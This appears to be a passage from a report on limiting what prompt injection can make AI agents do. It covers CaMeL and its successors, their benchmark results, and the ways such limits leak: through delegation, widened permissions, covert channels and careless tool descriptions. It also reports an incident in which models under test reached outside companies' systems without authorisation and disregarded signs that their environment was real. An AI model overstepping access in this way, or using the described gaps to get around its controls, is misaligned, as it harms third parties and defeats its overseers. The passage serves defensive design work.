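CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, limits what untrusted text can make an agent do. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. One model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts what the plan needs from the untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the developer's rules.

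A web page that the agent reads therefore cannot add a step to the plan. It can still influence which planned branch the agent takes and supply false information. If a page gives the wrong date for a concert, the agent will report the wrong date.

This guarantee does not automatically extend to a team of agents. One agent may treat text as untrusted data but then include it in a request that a second agent treats as trusted instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, this problem can arise in any team where one agent calls another as a tool and at least one tool returns untrusted data. The paper's system, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The table compares the two systems on teams of agents, with results averaged over five models.

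| | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Untrusted data cannot add steps to the plan of the agent that fetched it | Untrusted data cannot add steps to any agent's plan |
| Successful attacks (12.9% with neither) | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Tasks lost, all five models | 21.6 points | 24.8 points |
| Tasks lost, two strongest models | 13.4 points | About 14 points |

The attack rates and the losses come from different benchmarks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested both systems without rules about who may read which data, so the losses come from protecting the plan alone. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without either system, which may mean only that the attacks were too weak for it.

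Agents bounded this way are less useful mostly because they have to plan in advance. The choir's agent could plan to read a letter and summarise it, but it couldn't plan to read a letter and carry out any reasonable request in it. The loss is greatest on open-ended tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks that change as the agent works, and every one made agents based on GPT-4o much less useful. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL let no attacks through on that benchmark but also completed no tasks, for any model tested. AutoDojo notes that CaMeL needs extensive rules written for each set of tasks. An attack rate means little without the share of tasks completed, because an agent that does nothing also lets no attacks through.

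Newer systems try to recover some of this usefulness. When a rule blocks a step, *APPA* (2026) looks for a permitted way to continue instead of abandoning the task. It completed 64.2–91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

Before any tool runs, CaMeLoT checks the fixed plan against rules about the order of events, such as a rule that a person must approve before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. The software converts the plan into a finite diagram and checks every path through it, which is possible because the plan can't grow while it runs. It treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. In a test with a small Claude model on 97 ordinary tasks with no attacks, CaMeL and CaMeLoT each completed 42 tasks and blocked 17.

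### What the bounds assume

All these limits depend on accurate descriptions of the tools. ChainCaps needs a file for each tool that states what the tool can affect and what budget its output may have. With files written by experts, it blocked every attack in one test and completed every ordinary task. With carelessly written files, it blocked only 27.3% of attacks and completed half of the ordinary tasks. About a tenth of public MCP tools have descriptions that don't match their code, so developers can't simply copy what a tool's provider declares. Tools can also change after a review, so Zhou and Zhang suggest that developers compare versions and reconsider a tool's permission each time it changes.

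The software enforcing the limit also has to monitor every movement of data. ChainCaps monitors only calls that pass through it and doesn't cover covert channels. The far more thorough proof for seL4 also left out timing channels.

Limits can be lost as permissions pass from one part of a system to another. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, but the system turns this into a general permission to send mail. The mail service checks that permission correctly and would still deliver the summary to anyone. A limit can also be lost through delegation. If an agent that may buy one piano delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one, they could buy two. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record in which each reserves the purchase before making it.

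A limit can be correctly specified but not implemented. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic criticised the models for disregarding evidence that their surroundings were real. It also believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its first search of about 141,000 records found only three of the four incidents.

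Some limits depend on cryptography. The signed tokens in ChainCaps, for example, are useful only if the agent can't forge them. Most of the limits in this section hold however clever the model is, but a cryptographic limit assumes that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a reasonable time. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms, so the statement gives no reason to think that ChainCaps's tokens are affected. But the weaknesses existed before anyone found them, so any limit that relied on the affected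 mathematics was already less secure than its designers believed.

### Narrow agents and general ones

A tight bound is easiest to set for an agent with a narrow job. The choir's agent can read three files and write only to the secretary, so a short list covers everyone it can contact directly and everything it can disclose. A better model would not lengthen that list, but it might use the same access more effectively, for example by writing messages that persuade the secretary to forward them. A limit on where data may go doesn't limit what people do with it once it arrives, and it doesn't stop the agent from giving the secretary a wrong figure.

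For a general assistant that runs code and browses the web, the same methods give a much looser bound. If the agent may send data to any website, its permitted destinations include nearly everyone with an internet connection. Labels can still protect particular files, but only by cutting the agent off from the web once it has read them, and many useful jobs require both the files and the web. For example, an assistant asked to compare a confidential quotation with prices online has to send some information from the quotation to the web. It might search for the product without revealing the quoted price, but someone would have to write a rule that allows the search and keeps the price private.

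Developers can often do better by dividing the work between agents. One agent could collect prices from the web without seeing the quotation, and a second, with no internet connection, could make the comparison. This works if the web search does not depend on anything confidential. If the first agent needs to know which supplier made the offer, some of the quotation has to be shared with it, and a person or a rule has to determine how much. Asking a person each time keeps the limit flexible, but people who receive many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

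A loose bound can still be useful. An agent that can run any program on a computer with no network connection and no valuable files can produce an enormous number of outcomes, but nearly all of them affect only that computer. Its developer can erase the computer after each task without knowing what the programs did. If the same agent had a browser and a company's passwords, it might run the same programs, but the developer would need to know much more about what they do.
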